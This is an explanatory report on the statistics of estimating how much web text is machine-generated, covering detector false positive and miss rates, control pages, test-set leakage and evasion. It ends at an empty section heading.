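Correcting an estimate can increase its average squared error, according to a 2003 analysis by Greiner that Fiedler cites, because the correction replaces a steady bias with random error. With Graphite's original error rates and a true share of 50%, the flagged share is 1.8 points too high on average. If researchers had measured each error rate on only 30 texts, chance errors in those rates would typically move the corrected share by about 2.1 points, so the uncorrected share would be slightly more accurate. Graphite tested its detector on 15,894 human and 6,009 machine articles, so the chance error from its test is negligible.

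### An unknown miss rate

The variance formula assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the kind of text being counted. Test texts are never a random sample of machine-generated text on the web, and this causes more uncertainty than anything the formula accounts for.

Suppose a detector with a 2% false positive rate flags 35% of a sample of 10,000 pages. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's sensitivity on English text ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, depending on the test collection. Their combined sensitivity estimate for entirely machine-generated text was 0.725.

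| Sensitivity | Miss rate | Corrected share | Margin from sampling pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 34% | 51.6% | ±1.5 points |
| 0.725 | 27.5% | 46.8% | ±1.3 points |
| 1.00 | 0% | 33.7% | ±1.0 points |

The estimates differ by up to 18 points, although they all come from the same pages and the same flags. A study that reported "46.8%, plus or minus 1.3 points" would state the sampling error correctly but make the estimate seem more certain than it is. Sampling a million pages would reduce the margin to about 0.13 points without narrowing the 18-point range.

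A larger detector test wouldn't necessarily help either. Testing on more texts from one collection gives a more precise miss rate for that collection, but miss rates differ between collections because they contain different kinds of text from different models. Researchers need a collection that resembles the machine-generated text on the web, and to build one they would have to know what that text is like, including the part that detectors miss.

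The choice of test data affects the corrected estimate. Visokay and colleagues would have measured a sensitivity of 0.899 instead of 0.725 if they had kept test texts that overlapped with the detector's training data. In this example, the higher sensitivity would have lowered the corrected share from 46.8% to 37.5%.

When machine text is rare, the false positive rate is the bigger problem. The next table varies one rate at a time, for flagged shares of 5% and 35%.

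| Assumed error rates | Flagged 5% | Flagged 35% |
|---|---|---|
| False positives 1%, sensitivity 0.725 | 5.6% | 47.6% |
| False positives 4.5%, sensitivity 0.725 | 0.7% | 44.9% |
| False positives 2%, sensitivity 0.66 | 4.7% | 51.6% |
| False positives 2%, sensitivity 1.00 | 3.1% | 33.7% |

When the detector flags 5% of the sample, using the higher false positive rate instead of the lower one cuts the estimate to an eighth. When it flags 35%, the same change lowers the estimate by less than three percentage points, and the estimate depends mainly on the detector's sensitivity.

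These numbers aren't corrections of the two published figures of 35%, because the sensitivities in the table may not apply to either. Dolezal and colleagues used a different detector, and Bestvater and colleagues used Open Pangram with a different threshold. The sampling error is also larger in the Pew study, because its 35% comes from at most about 1,500 dated pages. With a sensitivity of 0.725, the margin for 1,500 pages would be 3.4 points, which is still small compared with 18.

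### What a test on 20 texts can establish

The upper bound of about 14% for a perfect score on 20 human texts, the number Dolezal and colleagues used in each length group, comes from a short calculation. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction *e* of human texts, the chance that it flags none of 20 is (1 − *e*)<sup>20</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *e* at which this chance falls to 5%:

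$$(1 - e)^{20} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%$$

A detector with an error rate of 13.9% would classify 20 texts without a mistake about one time in twenty. The same upper bound of 13.9% applies to the miss rate if a detector catches all 20 machine texts in a test.

Suppose a detector with this record flags 35% of web pages. If its false positive rate is 13.9% and it misses no machine text, the true share is (0.35 − 0.139) ÷ 0.861, or 24.5%. If it has no false positives but misses 13.9% of machine text, the true share is 0.35 ÷ 0.861, or 40.7%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 41%, even though the detector classified all 40 test texts correctly. If both error rates were at their upper bounds, the errors would partly offset each other and the true share would be about 29%.

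Pooling the length groups tightens this considerably. If a detector made no mistakes in five groups, with 100 human and 100 machine texts in total, the upper bound on each rate would fall to about 3%, and a flagged 35% would correspond to a true share between 33% and 36%. To get the bound down to 1%, researchers need about 300 texts of each kind with no errors. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of texts.)

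Pooling makes sense only if the detector is about equally reliable in all the groups. Dolezal and colleagues score paragraphs of at least 100 words, so results for texts of 10 or 20 words are of little use in judging their estimate and should not be pooled. The bound also accounts only for chance variation. It would apply to web pages if the 100 texts were a random sample of web text, but they came from a detector test. The 35% estimate could therefore be too high or too low by more than the pooled range indicates.

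### Leaving the miss rate out

Some researchers correct for false positives and assume that there are no misses. The formula then becomes

$$\pi_{\text{floor}} = \frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

This simpler version gives a floor, as long as the value used for *f* is not too low, because any misses would make the denominator of the full formula smaller and the result larger. For a flagged share of 35% and a false positive rate of 2%, the floor is 33.7%. The flagged share alone gives no useful ceiling, because the detector might be missing most of the machine text.

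Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used this version on papers from arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, saying that many were machine-written. Elazar and Antoniak wanted to know whether reviews contained more machine text than other papers. Their main method, Alpha, estimates the machine-written share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives in their titles and abstracts.

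For computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true machine-generated share should have been close to zero, Alpha estimated 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. These figures were treated as false positive rates, and each group's estimates were corrected with its own rate. For 2023 to 2025, the corrected shares were 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers.

Working backwards from the corrected shares gives uncorrected shares of about 32% for reviews and 16% for other papers. More than half of that gap was therefore detector error. If Elazar and Antoniak had used the 1.9% error rate to correct both groups, they would have put reviews at about 30% and concluded that reviews were more than twice as likely as other papers to be machine-written.

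Fiedler found that sharing error rates did even more harm in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. The automatic grader judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. After a correction that used the same error rates for both, the better model appeared worse, and the interval excluded the true value. The same could happen when comparing countries, languages or kinds of website.

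Elazar and Antoniak assume that the miss rate is negligible and set it to zero. They cite earlier tests in which Alpha's error was below 2.4%, but their own check on old reviews found an error of 13.1%, so the earlier tests are weak evidence of how often Alpha misses machine text in these papers. If Alpha missed 20% of machine text, the corrected shares would be about 28% and 18% instead of 21.4% and 14.0%.

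Even the floor depends on assumptions. Alpha doesn't flag individual papers, so using its estimate for old papers as a false positive rate assumes that the estimate rises linearly with the share of machine text, as a count of flagged papers would. Elazar and Antoniak note that the false positive rate must also have stayed the same since 2022. If scientists have started using the adjectives that language models use heavily, the rate has risen and the corrected share could be too high.

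They also ran Pangram on 100 papers a month. It flagged none of the older papers, so its results needed no correction for false positives. It flagged 7.4% of reviews in 2023, below Alpha's corrected 12.9%, and 43.3% in 2025, far above Alpha's 28.2%. The Pangram figures are rough because only about 100 of the papers it checked each year were reviews, and the margin of error for 2023 is nearly five points. If Alpha missed about 30% of machine-generated reviews, correcting for that would bring the two estimates together in 2025 but widen the gap in 2023.

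## How is the false positive rate measured?

To measure a detector's false positive rate, researchers need texts that they know people wrote. A web archive can supply millions of them because it records when it copied each page. A page that Common Crawl captured in 2020 can't contain text from ChatGPT, so a detector that flags it as machine-generated is almost certainly wrong. The share of such pages that a detector flags is an estimate of its false positive rate.

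Control pages also come from the same archive as the pages researchers want to classify, so they include the shop listings, forum threads and half-extracted menus that a collection of essays and news stories leaves out. There are enough control pages for researchers to measure a separate false positive rate for each kind of page.

A few flags on text from before ChatGPT may be correct, because people published some text from OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, before 2022. Visokay and colleagues end their control period in January 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models that preceded ChatGPT came into use, while Graphite includes articles dated up to November 2022. Both studies count these correct flags as false positives, which makes the measured rate slightly too high and the corrected share of machine text slightly too low.

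### The measured rates

| Study | Detector | Control pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, October 2025 | Surfer | 15,894 articles dated January 2020 to November 2022 | 4.2% |
| Graphite, May 2026 | Pangram | About 15,700 articles with the same range of dates | 1.84% |
| | Copyleaks | Same articles | 1.84% |
| | GPTZero | Same articles | 1.36% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Open Pangram | English-language pages captured in 2021 and 2022 | About 1% |
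| Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram | 1.34 million English-only pages captured from 2019 to 2021 | 4.5% |
| | Open Pangram | About 433,000 bilingual pages from the same crawls | 28.5% |
| | Binoculars | Same English-only pages | 3.0% |
| | Binoculars | Same bilingual pages | 2.8% |
| | Pangram 4 | 20,100 pages from the same crawls, in all languages | 0.01% |

Chance explains very little of this spread. Even for Graphite's 4.2%, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.3 points if the articles are independent. The rates differ because the detectors, thresholds and pages differ. Graphite counts an article as machine text only if the detector attributes most of it to a model (for GPTZero, it also counts articles labelled "mixed"). The other two teams also count pages that a model only edited, which makes false positives more likely.

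### How a 1% threshold produced 4.5% and 28.5%

The EditLens texts on which Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's 1% threshold are nearly all continuous prose, and detectors find such material easy. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark. (A perfect score on 200 texts is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.5%.)

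Rates on real pages depend heavily on the kind of page. These are some of the rates that Visokay and colleagues found on English-only control pages:

| Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| .com domains | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu domains | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central domains | 2.7% | 2.9% |

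Binoculars does worst on short pages, as expected, because it needs enough text to accumulate evidence. Open Pangram does worst on long pages and on the most central domains, which include large platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix. Site templates are a likely cause, and they also seem to make its false positives cluster within domains. A travel site, for example, might use the same four paragraphs for every town and change only the name. Such text is smooth, generic and repetitive, and the reviews and news that Open Pangram was trained on probably contain little like it.

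Because false positives cluster by site, the measured rate is less stable than you would expect from the number of pages. A detector that flags every page on 3% of sites and no others has a false positive rate of 3%, but that rate depends on which sites the crawler visited. A popular website builder could also change it by rewording its standard pages, even if nobody's writing style changed.

The 28.5% false positive rate for bilingual pages probably arose because Visokay and colleagues scored them with the English threshold, which they had set on purely English text. Common Crawl's language label covers the whole captured page, including menus and footers, so a German shop with an English menu may count as bilingual. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the same pages, so the problem is specific to Open Pangram. Bilingual pages make up about a quarter of the control pages that contain English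 but about two-thirds of Open Pangram's false positives on those pages. A study that used Open Pangram and accepted any page with some English would need to correct for a much higher false positive rate than one that accepted only English pages.

Bestvater and colleagues measured a rate of about 1% with the same detector. Part of the difference from 4.5% comes from the sample, because Visokay and colleagues deliberately drew many pages from central domains, where Open Pangram makes the most errors. Weighting their six centrality groups by each group's share of all eligible pages lowers the 4.5% to about 3.2%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the threshold and from differences in text extraction. Bestvater and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.2 to bring Open Pangram's results close to those of Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector that flagged very few of the early pages. Both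 rates depend on the threshold and the page selection, so a study that borrows one of them has to use the same threshold and page selection.

### Were the flagged pages really human-written?

If people had already published a lot of machine text by 2021, some of the flags on control pages would be correct. To check this, Visokay and colleagues drew 670 pages at random from each of their 30 control crawls, 20,100 in all, and ran about the first 750 words of each through Pangram 4, the stronger commercial detector. It flagged two pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 pages, but Pangram 4 did not label any part of those 1,593 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

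This is good evidence that the 1,593 flags were errors, but if Pangram 4 has the same gap as Pangram v3, it could have missed the text that the check was meant to find. In Dolezal and colleagues' test, v3 missed two old OpenAI models, which were built to continue a text rather than follow instructions. Most machine text from before 2022 came from models of that kind.

The use of GPT-3 grew during 2021 and 2022, so if early machine text had caused the flags, their share should have grown too. Bestvater and colleagues report that the flagged share of .com pages in the four half-years of that period was 1.09%, 1.04%, 1.08% and 1.07%. It jumped to 1.63% in the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. A constant error rate would produce this pattern.

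### Captured early, or only dated early

As controls, Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues used pages that Common Crawl captured before ChatGPT's release (or, for the last weeks of 2022, just after it), and nobody can edit these stored captures. Graphite used articles whose code gives a publication date before the release, but these articles may have changed between that date and the crawl.

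A site's owner might have a chatbot rewrite an article from 2021 and keep the original date, or give a new machine-generated article an old date to make the site look established. A detector that flags either article is right, but the study counts the flag as a false positive.

Graphite's description of its data doesn't rule this out. The note under its 2026 results gives the source as ["Common Crawl (3/2026)"]. If that means the March 2026 crawl, the crawler fetched the control articles more than three years after ChatGPT's release, but it may mean the month when Graphite assembled the data. The 2026 study extended the sample from the October 2025 study and has almost the same number of control articles, so many of them may come from earlier crawls. The October 2025 study doesn't name a crawl, and neither study required the capture itself to predate the release.

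The other studies provide an indirect test, because they ran commercial Pangram detectors on pages with early captures. Pangram 4 flagged 0.01% of these pages, and allowing for chance, its false positive rate should be below about 0.04%. Bestvater and colleagues describe the estimates from Pangram 3.3 as very low. Dolezal and colleagues ran Pangram v3 on the oldest capture of each page and report a share of about zero for the months before the release. Graphite's 1.84% for Pangram is more than a hundred times the 0.01% for Pangram 4.

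Backdated and rewritten articles would explain this gap. If Pangram made almost no errors on Graphite's control articles, a little under 2% of those articles would have to contain machine text, which seems quite possible for sites that publish to attract search traffic. But the gap could also come from the type of page, because Graphite kept only articles and list-style articles, and formulaic marketing copy may get more false positives than the average page. It could also come from differences between the versions of Pangram.

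The overlap between the articles flagged by Graphite's three detectors would help show whether rewritten articles caused most of the flags. If the detectors' errors were independent, Pangram and Copyleaks would both flag only about five of the 15,700 control articles by chance, and all three detectors would probably flag none in common. If rewritten articles caused most of the flags, all three would flag up to about 200 of the same articles. A large overlap wouldn't be conclusive, since the same bland human prose could cause false positives in all three, but a small one would nearly rule out rewriting as the main cause. Graphite has published the classification of every article, so anybody can count the overlap. A more direct test would be to run the detectors on a Wayback Machine capture of each flagged article from before the release.

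This hardly matters for Graphite's own estimate, because its flagged share is near 50%, but it does matter for anyone who applies the 1.84% rate to pages where machine text is rare. Surfer's 4.2% is probably mostly real error. The other detectors flagged less than 2% of the later control articles, so if Surfer's control articles were similar, rewriting could account for less than half of the 4.2%.

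### Does the rate stay the same after 2022?

Researchers measure the false positive rate on human-written control pages from 2022 or earlier and apply it to pages from 2026. This works only if the detector mislabels today's human-written pages at the same rate as the older ones.

People seem to be picking up the vocabulary of language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in them after its release, and the researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with the expected trend. Some of the speakers may have been reading scripts that a model wrote. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, avoided that problem by using unscripted speech. They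 still found a moderate increase, but leave open whether exposure to AI caused it or the words were becoming more popular anyway.

Writers can also start avoiding these words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites earlier research in which several of them became much rarer in early 2024, after people learned to see them as signs of machine writing, while others, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. A person who now avoids "delve" may be less likely to trigger a detector than they were in 2021.

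Data from the web itself can't separate the two groups of authors, but they do show that vocabulary is an incomplete explanation for the rise in flags. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 12 uses of typical model words per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 26 in early 2024. In 2026 the count was still 26. Over those last two years, the flagged share of .com pages rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. If Open Pangram were mainly reacting to fashionable words, its flags should have levelled off too. (The use of em dashes did double over the same period.)

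The flagged share is also an upper limit on the false positive rate. As long as a detector flags machine text more often than human text, the share of all pages it flags can't be lower than the share of human pages it flags. In 2026, Open Pangram flagged 1.03% of .edu pages in the Pew sample, compared with about 0.5% in 2021 and 2022. Even if all the 2026 flags are wrong, the false positive rate on .edu pages has risen by only about half a percentage point.

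However, most pages in a crawl are old, and a change in style would affect only the new ones. If a quarter of the .edu pages are new and the old ones still have a false positive rate of 0.5%, the rate on the new pages could be as high as 2.6%. The 1.03% ceiling for .edu pages is also based on only about 16 flagged pages. The ceiling for .com pages is 9.4%, which is too high to be useful.

The mix of pages also changes. In Visokay and colleagues' data, pages of at least 300 words grew from 49% to 54% of eligible pages between 2019 and 2026, and Open Pangram makes most of its errors on long pages. Applying their false positive rates for each page length to the 2026 mix raises the average rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Unrecorded changes, such as new site templates, could have a larger effect.

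Without control pages from after 2022, we can't tell from the flags alone whether a rise in flags comes from more machine text or more false positives. In a pilot analysis, Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift freely from crawl to crawl, and their model attributed much of the recent rise in flags to more false positives. The estimated share of machine text at the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and the model fit about as well as before. Their published estimate of about 24% assumes that the false positive rate changed at most once, just after the control period.

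To measure the current rate directly, researchers would need recent texts that they know people wrote without a model. Such texts are scarce, and the AITDNA collection has only 95. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its false positive rate could still be about 3%. These texts are also essays written for a study, so the rate on web pages could differ.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence that false positive rates vary between groups of writers is the 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native speakers of English. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, in the same experiment, the detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders but flagged many more of these essays after ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary.

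Newer detectors seem to do much better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged almost no applicants for even one essay, and the rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. By 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Without the early essays as controls, that gap could be mistaken for bias against non-native writers.

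Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, a stricter rule than Graphite's, so their near-zero rate doesn't contradict Graphite's 1.36%. A low rate for one detector also doesn't imply a low rate for others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the machine score on some detectors and raised it on others, and for seven of the 13 the shift was large enough to matter in practice.

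A false positive rate that varies between groups of writers does little harm to a web-wide estimate as long as the mix of authors stays the same, because the control pages already include non-native writers. But that mix is probably changing, since the rate applies only to pages that people still write themselves, and those who have switched to chatbots are not a random group. If the writers of formulaic marketing copy switched first, the remaining human pages would be easier to recognise as human than the older control pages, and the rate measured on the control pages would be too high. This would counteract any rise in the false positive rate caused by people adopting the vocabulary of language models, but nobody has measured the size of either effect.

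## How is the miss rate measured?

Researchers can measure false positives on old web pages because a page captured in 2020 almost certainly has a human author. They can't do the same for misses, because there is no date after which every web page is machine-written.

It is hard to collect a representative sample of machine-written web pages for measuring the miss rate. If researchers choose the pages with a detector, the sample contains none of the pages that the detector misses. If they search for leftover chatbot phrases such as "as an AI language model", they mostly find pages whose publishers pasted in text without reading it, and those are probably easier to detect than most. Researchers therefore test detectors on text that they or others generated with a model. The measured miss rates vary widely, from 0% to 64% even for detectors from one company, Pangram Labs.

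### Articles written for the test

For its May 2026 study, Graphite took articles published before November 2022 and had GPT-5 summarise each one in 100 words. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then each wrote 2,000 new articles from these summaries. The table shows the share of the new articles that each detector failed to flag.

| Detector | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
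|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 3.50% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Copyleaks | 0.40% | 4.90% | 0.60% | 1.97% |
| GPTZero | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.07% |

With 2,000 articles per model, sampling error is small, and even the 4.9% rate has a margin of error of only about one point. GPTZero's miss rates may be low partly because Graphite counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI.

The averages give the three models equal weight, but publishers don't use them equally. If a share *w*ₖ of the machine text on the web is of kind *k*, and the detector misses a fraction *m*ₖ of that kind, its overall miss rate is

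$$m = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

Copyleaks' miss rate would be 0.4% if everybody used GPT-5 and 4.9% if everybody used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a small range. But the kind of text depends on more than the model. Graphite generated all 6,000 articles in the same way, without editing, and acknowledges that it didn't test AI drafts that a person then revises. Publishers also give models their own notes, product data or old articles to work from, and nobody knows how common each practice is.

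### The same models with a different prompt

Epoch AI, a research group, changed the prompt and kept nearly everything else the same. It had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages of about 500 words in the style of 99 real bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each passage, the same model then wrote another on the same topic from a prompt of a few words, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 passages of each type.

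| Detector | Missed, plain prompt | Missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 18% |

If the test had used only plain prompts, all three detectors would have looked nearly perfect. Among the imitations, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific passages but only 1% to 5% of the fiction. For blog posts, the genre closest to ordinary web pages, the miss rates were 4% for Pangram, 6% for GPTZero and 19% for Originality.ai. These genre figures are rough, because each comes from 99 passages.

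Few web publishers ask a chatbot to imitate a named author, but a business that asks one to match the tone of its existing pages is doing something similar. If businesses do this, the miss rate for ordinary web text probably lies between the two columns, and Graphite's test is close to the easy end of that range.

### RAID and the multilingual collection

Visokay and colleagues mainly used collections built by other researchers. On RAID, a benchmark of text from many language models, the miss rates were far higher than in Graphite's test. Open Pangram caught 72.0% of the machine text, and Binoculars caught 72.7%. Across all the English collections outside Open Pangram's training data, Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the machine text, and Binoculars caught between 36% and 73%.

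For other languages, the team measured the miss rate on a collection of student essays, scientific papers, peer reviews, news and social media posts. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the machine-generated text in it and Binoculars caught 15.1%, whereas the commercial Pangram 4 caught 70.8%. The collection includes Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, but not French, Dutch, Japanese or Spanish. Of the non-English pages in the web sample, 55.5% are in languages that appear in none of the team's test collections, so the 36.3% is an average over a different mix of languages from the one in the web sample.

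Visokay and colleagues treat the 36.3% as a floor, partly because Pangram 4's better result shows that the missed texts were detectable. But that result doesn't show that Open Pangram does better on web pages than on this collection. Open Pangram could do worse on pages in Japanese, for example.

At such low sensitivities, the difference has a large effect on the corrected share. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and flags 7% of non-English pages. The corrected share is 17% if the detector's sensitivity is 0.363, but 12% if it is 0.5. If 0.363 is a floor, the published estimate of 17.0% for non-English pages is too high, and the gap between English and other languages is wider than the study reports.

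### Older and newer models

The machine text in RAID and the multilingual collection comes mostly from 2023 models. Open Pangram's developers trained it on text from later models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so some of its misses on RAID may be due to older styles that were rare in its training data.

Whether that makes RAID a bad test depends on which share researchers want to estimate. Pages generated in 2023 are still online, so estimating the machine-generated share of all pages now online requires a miss rate averaged over several years of models. Estimating the share among pages published this month requires the miss rate for the models that publishers use now. The same miss rate is right for both only if the detector catches text from old and new models equally well.

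Newer models aren't always harder to detect. In Graphite's test, Pangram and Copyleaks missed far more text from Gemini 3.1 Pro than from Claude Opus 4.6, although both models came out in the same month. In Epoch AI's imitation test, Pangram missed 20% of the Gemini passages and 5% of those from each of the other two models, but Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5.

### Edited text and thresholds

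Detectors miss far more text when a model has only edited it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. ProseLens, an open trained detector, missed 6.1% of the texts that a model had written outright and 54.3% of the human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. They also prompted ordinary language models to identify who had written each text, and the best of these missed only about 17% of the edited text.

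Some of those misses are disagreements over what counts as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model, and in the lightest edits in one dataset, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram 4.1 labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain level, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on edited texts. Graphite avoided the problem by testing only unedited articles, so its miss rates can't correct an estimate that includes AI-assisted pages.

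The miss rate also depends on the detector's threshold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the language models that Desai and colleagues tried as a detector, caught 82.7% of AI prose at its normal setting, with a false positive rate of 2.15%. At a stricter threshold that held the false positive rate to 1%, it caught only 62.0%.

If a detector can return a "mixed" verdict, measuring its miss rate also requires a rule for whether "mixed" counts as a miss. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because a model had written every word of the test passages. Counting it as a detection, as Graphite did for GPTZero, would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%. The rule can also affect the miss rate on long pages. Pangram says that before version 3.3, its detector sometimes labelled machine texts of over 2,000 words "mixed" because it misclassified passages near the end as human writing.

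### When the test resembles the training data

Visokay and colleagues also tested Open Pangram on the EditLens collection, where its results were nearly perfect. They left these results out of their estimate of its sensitivity because its developers had trained it on one part of that collection. The developers kept the test part separate, but the texts in both parts come from the same project and are very similar. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the detector during training and makes it look more accurate than it is.

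Leaving EditLens out lowered Open Pangram's sensitivity on fully machine-written English text from 0.899 to 0.725. Using the higher figure would make the corrected share about a fifth too low (0.725 ÷ 0.899 = 0.81), so a true share of 24% would come out as 19%.

A pooled sensitivity can be arbitrary because it depends on how many texts each collection supplies. Open Pangram's average is 0.899 with the EditLens texts and 0.725 without them. Even if it caught every EditLens text, those texts would have to make up at least 63% of the pool to produce that difference. Without them, the average is almost the same as the sensitivity on RAID alone (0.720), which suggests that RAID dominates the remaining pool. To avoid depending on one average, Visokay and colleagues gave their model each collection's results separately so that it could allow for differences between collections.

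They excluded EditLens only for Open Pangram. Binoculars has no training on labelled examples, so the collection is a fair test for it.

Outsiders can check whether a detector was trained on the test texts only if they know its training data, which they usually don't for commercial detectors. The 24 datasets that Desai and colleagues used are public and include the passages that Jabarian and Imas collected in 2025, so a company could have trained a 2026 detector on some of them. Graphite and Epoch AI avoided this problem by generating new texts. A detector may still have trained on other text from the same models, but that isn't a flaw in the test, because publishers use those models too.

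### Detectors and the models of late 2026

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a miss rate of 0.34%, a false positive rate of 0.004% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the fourth version of Pangram Labs' detector, released in July 2026. These figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts. If 99.66% of machine texts score above the threshold and 99.996% of human texts score below it, a random machine text must outscore a random human one at least 99.6% of the time. The AUROC is that probability, so it would have to be above 0.996. The error rates probably come from an easier set of texts than the AUROC does.

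Other teams found or implied higher miss rates for Pangram 4 and its successor, 4.1. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram Labs, found that version 4.1 missed 3.3% of 16,149 fully machine-written texts. Visokay and colleagues report that on RAID, version 4 missed 36% of the machine text that Open Pangram missed and 4% of the machine text that Open Pangram caught. Open Pangram missed 28% of the machine text, which implies that version 4 missed about 13% (0.36 × 28% + 0.04 × 72%).

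Comparisons published by detector companies need particular caution. In GPTZero's comparison, its own detector caught 99.6% of machine-generated texts, Pangram 3.2 caught 95.7%, and the weakest competitor caught 44.8%. The table compares the results for Pangram's detectors.

| Detector | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Epoch AI, plain prompts | 0% |
| Pangram 4 | Glickenhaus and colleagues | 0.34% |
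| Pangram (April 2026) | Graphite, three models | 1.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Desai and colleagues, 24 datasets | 3.3% |
| Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero, four kinds of text | 4.3% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Epoch AI, imitations | 10% |
| Pangram 4 | Visokay and colleagues, RAID | About 13% |
| Open Pangram | Visokay and colleagues, RAID | 28% |
| Pangram 4 | Visokay and colleagues, non-English | 29% |
| Open Pangram | Visokay and colleagues, non-English | 64% |

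The four results for Pangram 4 and 4.1 range from 0.34% to 29%, so most of the spread must come from differences in the test texts. To correct a web estimate, a researcher has to decide which of these test collections the web resembles.

These results don't isolate the models released since July 2026. The 3.3% from Desai and colleagues, for example, averages over old and new models. They separately tested 200 recent stories, half of them with prose by Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, both released in September 2026. The same two models acted as the detectors and judged the prose correctly for 98.7% and 96.5% of the stories, respectively. They therefore missed at most 2.6% and 7% of the machine-written stories, the rates if every error was a miss. Text from the newest models is still recognisable, at least in fiction and to detectors of the same generation.

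Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 American news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026. Nobody knows which of them were machine-written, so the researchers used Pangram 4.1's verdicts as the reference and couldn't measure Pangram's misses. Pangram labelled 188 articles as AI and 812 as human, but Claude Fable 5.2 flagged about 15 of the 812 as AI. If Fable was right about all 15, and Pangram was right about the 188, Pangram missed about 7% of the machine-written articles. If Fable was wrong about all 15, these articles reveal no misses by Pangram.

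Detector companies have to keep updating their products as new models appear. Pangram (2026) lists better detection of Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4 among the improvements in its May 2026 release. Claude 4.7 had come out in April and GPT-5.4 in March, so for several weeks publishers could use these models while the detector was worse at detecting their text. With a commercial detector, researchers can fix this later by running the new version on their stored pages.

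The downloadable Open Pangram model that Visokay and colleagues used doesn't change in this way, so results from different years are easier to compare. But if publishers move to language models whose text it detects less well, its miss rate rises unnoticed. The study's statistical model lets sensitivity shift once, after the control period ends in January 2022, and then holds it constant until August 2026. Nearly all the relevant changes in language models happened after that shift. The team had little choice, because they couldn't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of machine text using the flags alone.

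### Text altered to avoid detection

Some people alter machine text so that detectors won't flag it. Most test collections contain little or no such text, so the measured miss rates are too low. In FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), researchers at the University of Florida report that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors unable to tell machine text from human text. One of them, Patrick Traynor, concludes that the tools aren't reliable enough even to measure how much machine text there is.

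Altering machine text to evade detectors would seriously distort a web-wide estimate only if many publishers did it. By the formula for the overall miss rate, if 5% of the machine text on the web had been altered and a detector missed all of it, the miss rate would rise by at most five percentage points. If the altered share were 40%, the estimate would be badly wrong. A content farm that depends on search traffic has a reason to disguise its text, but a small business that wants a page about its opening hours doesn't.

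### What would measure it directly

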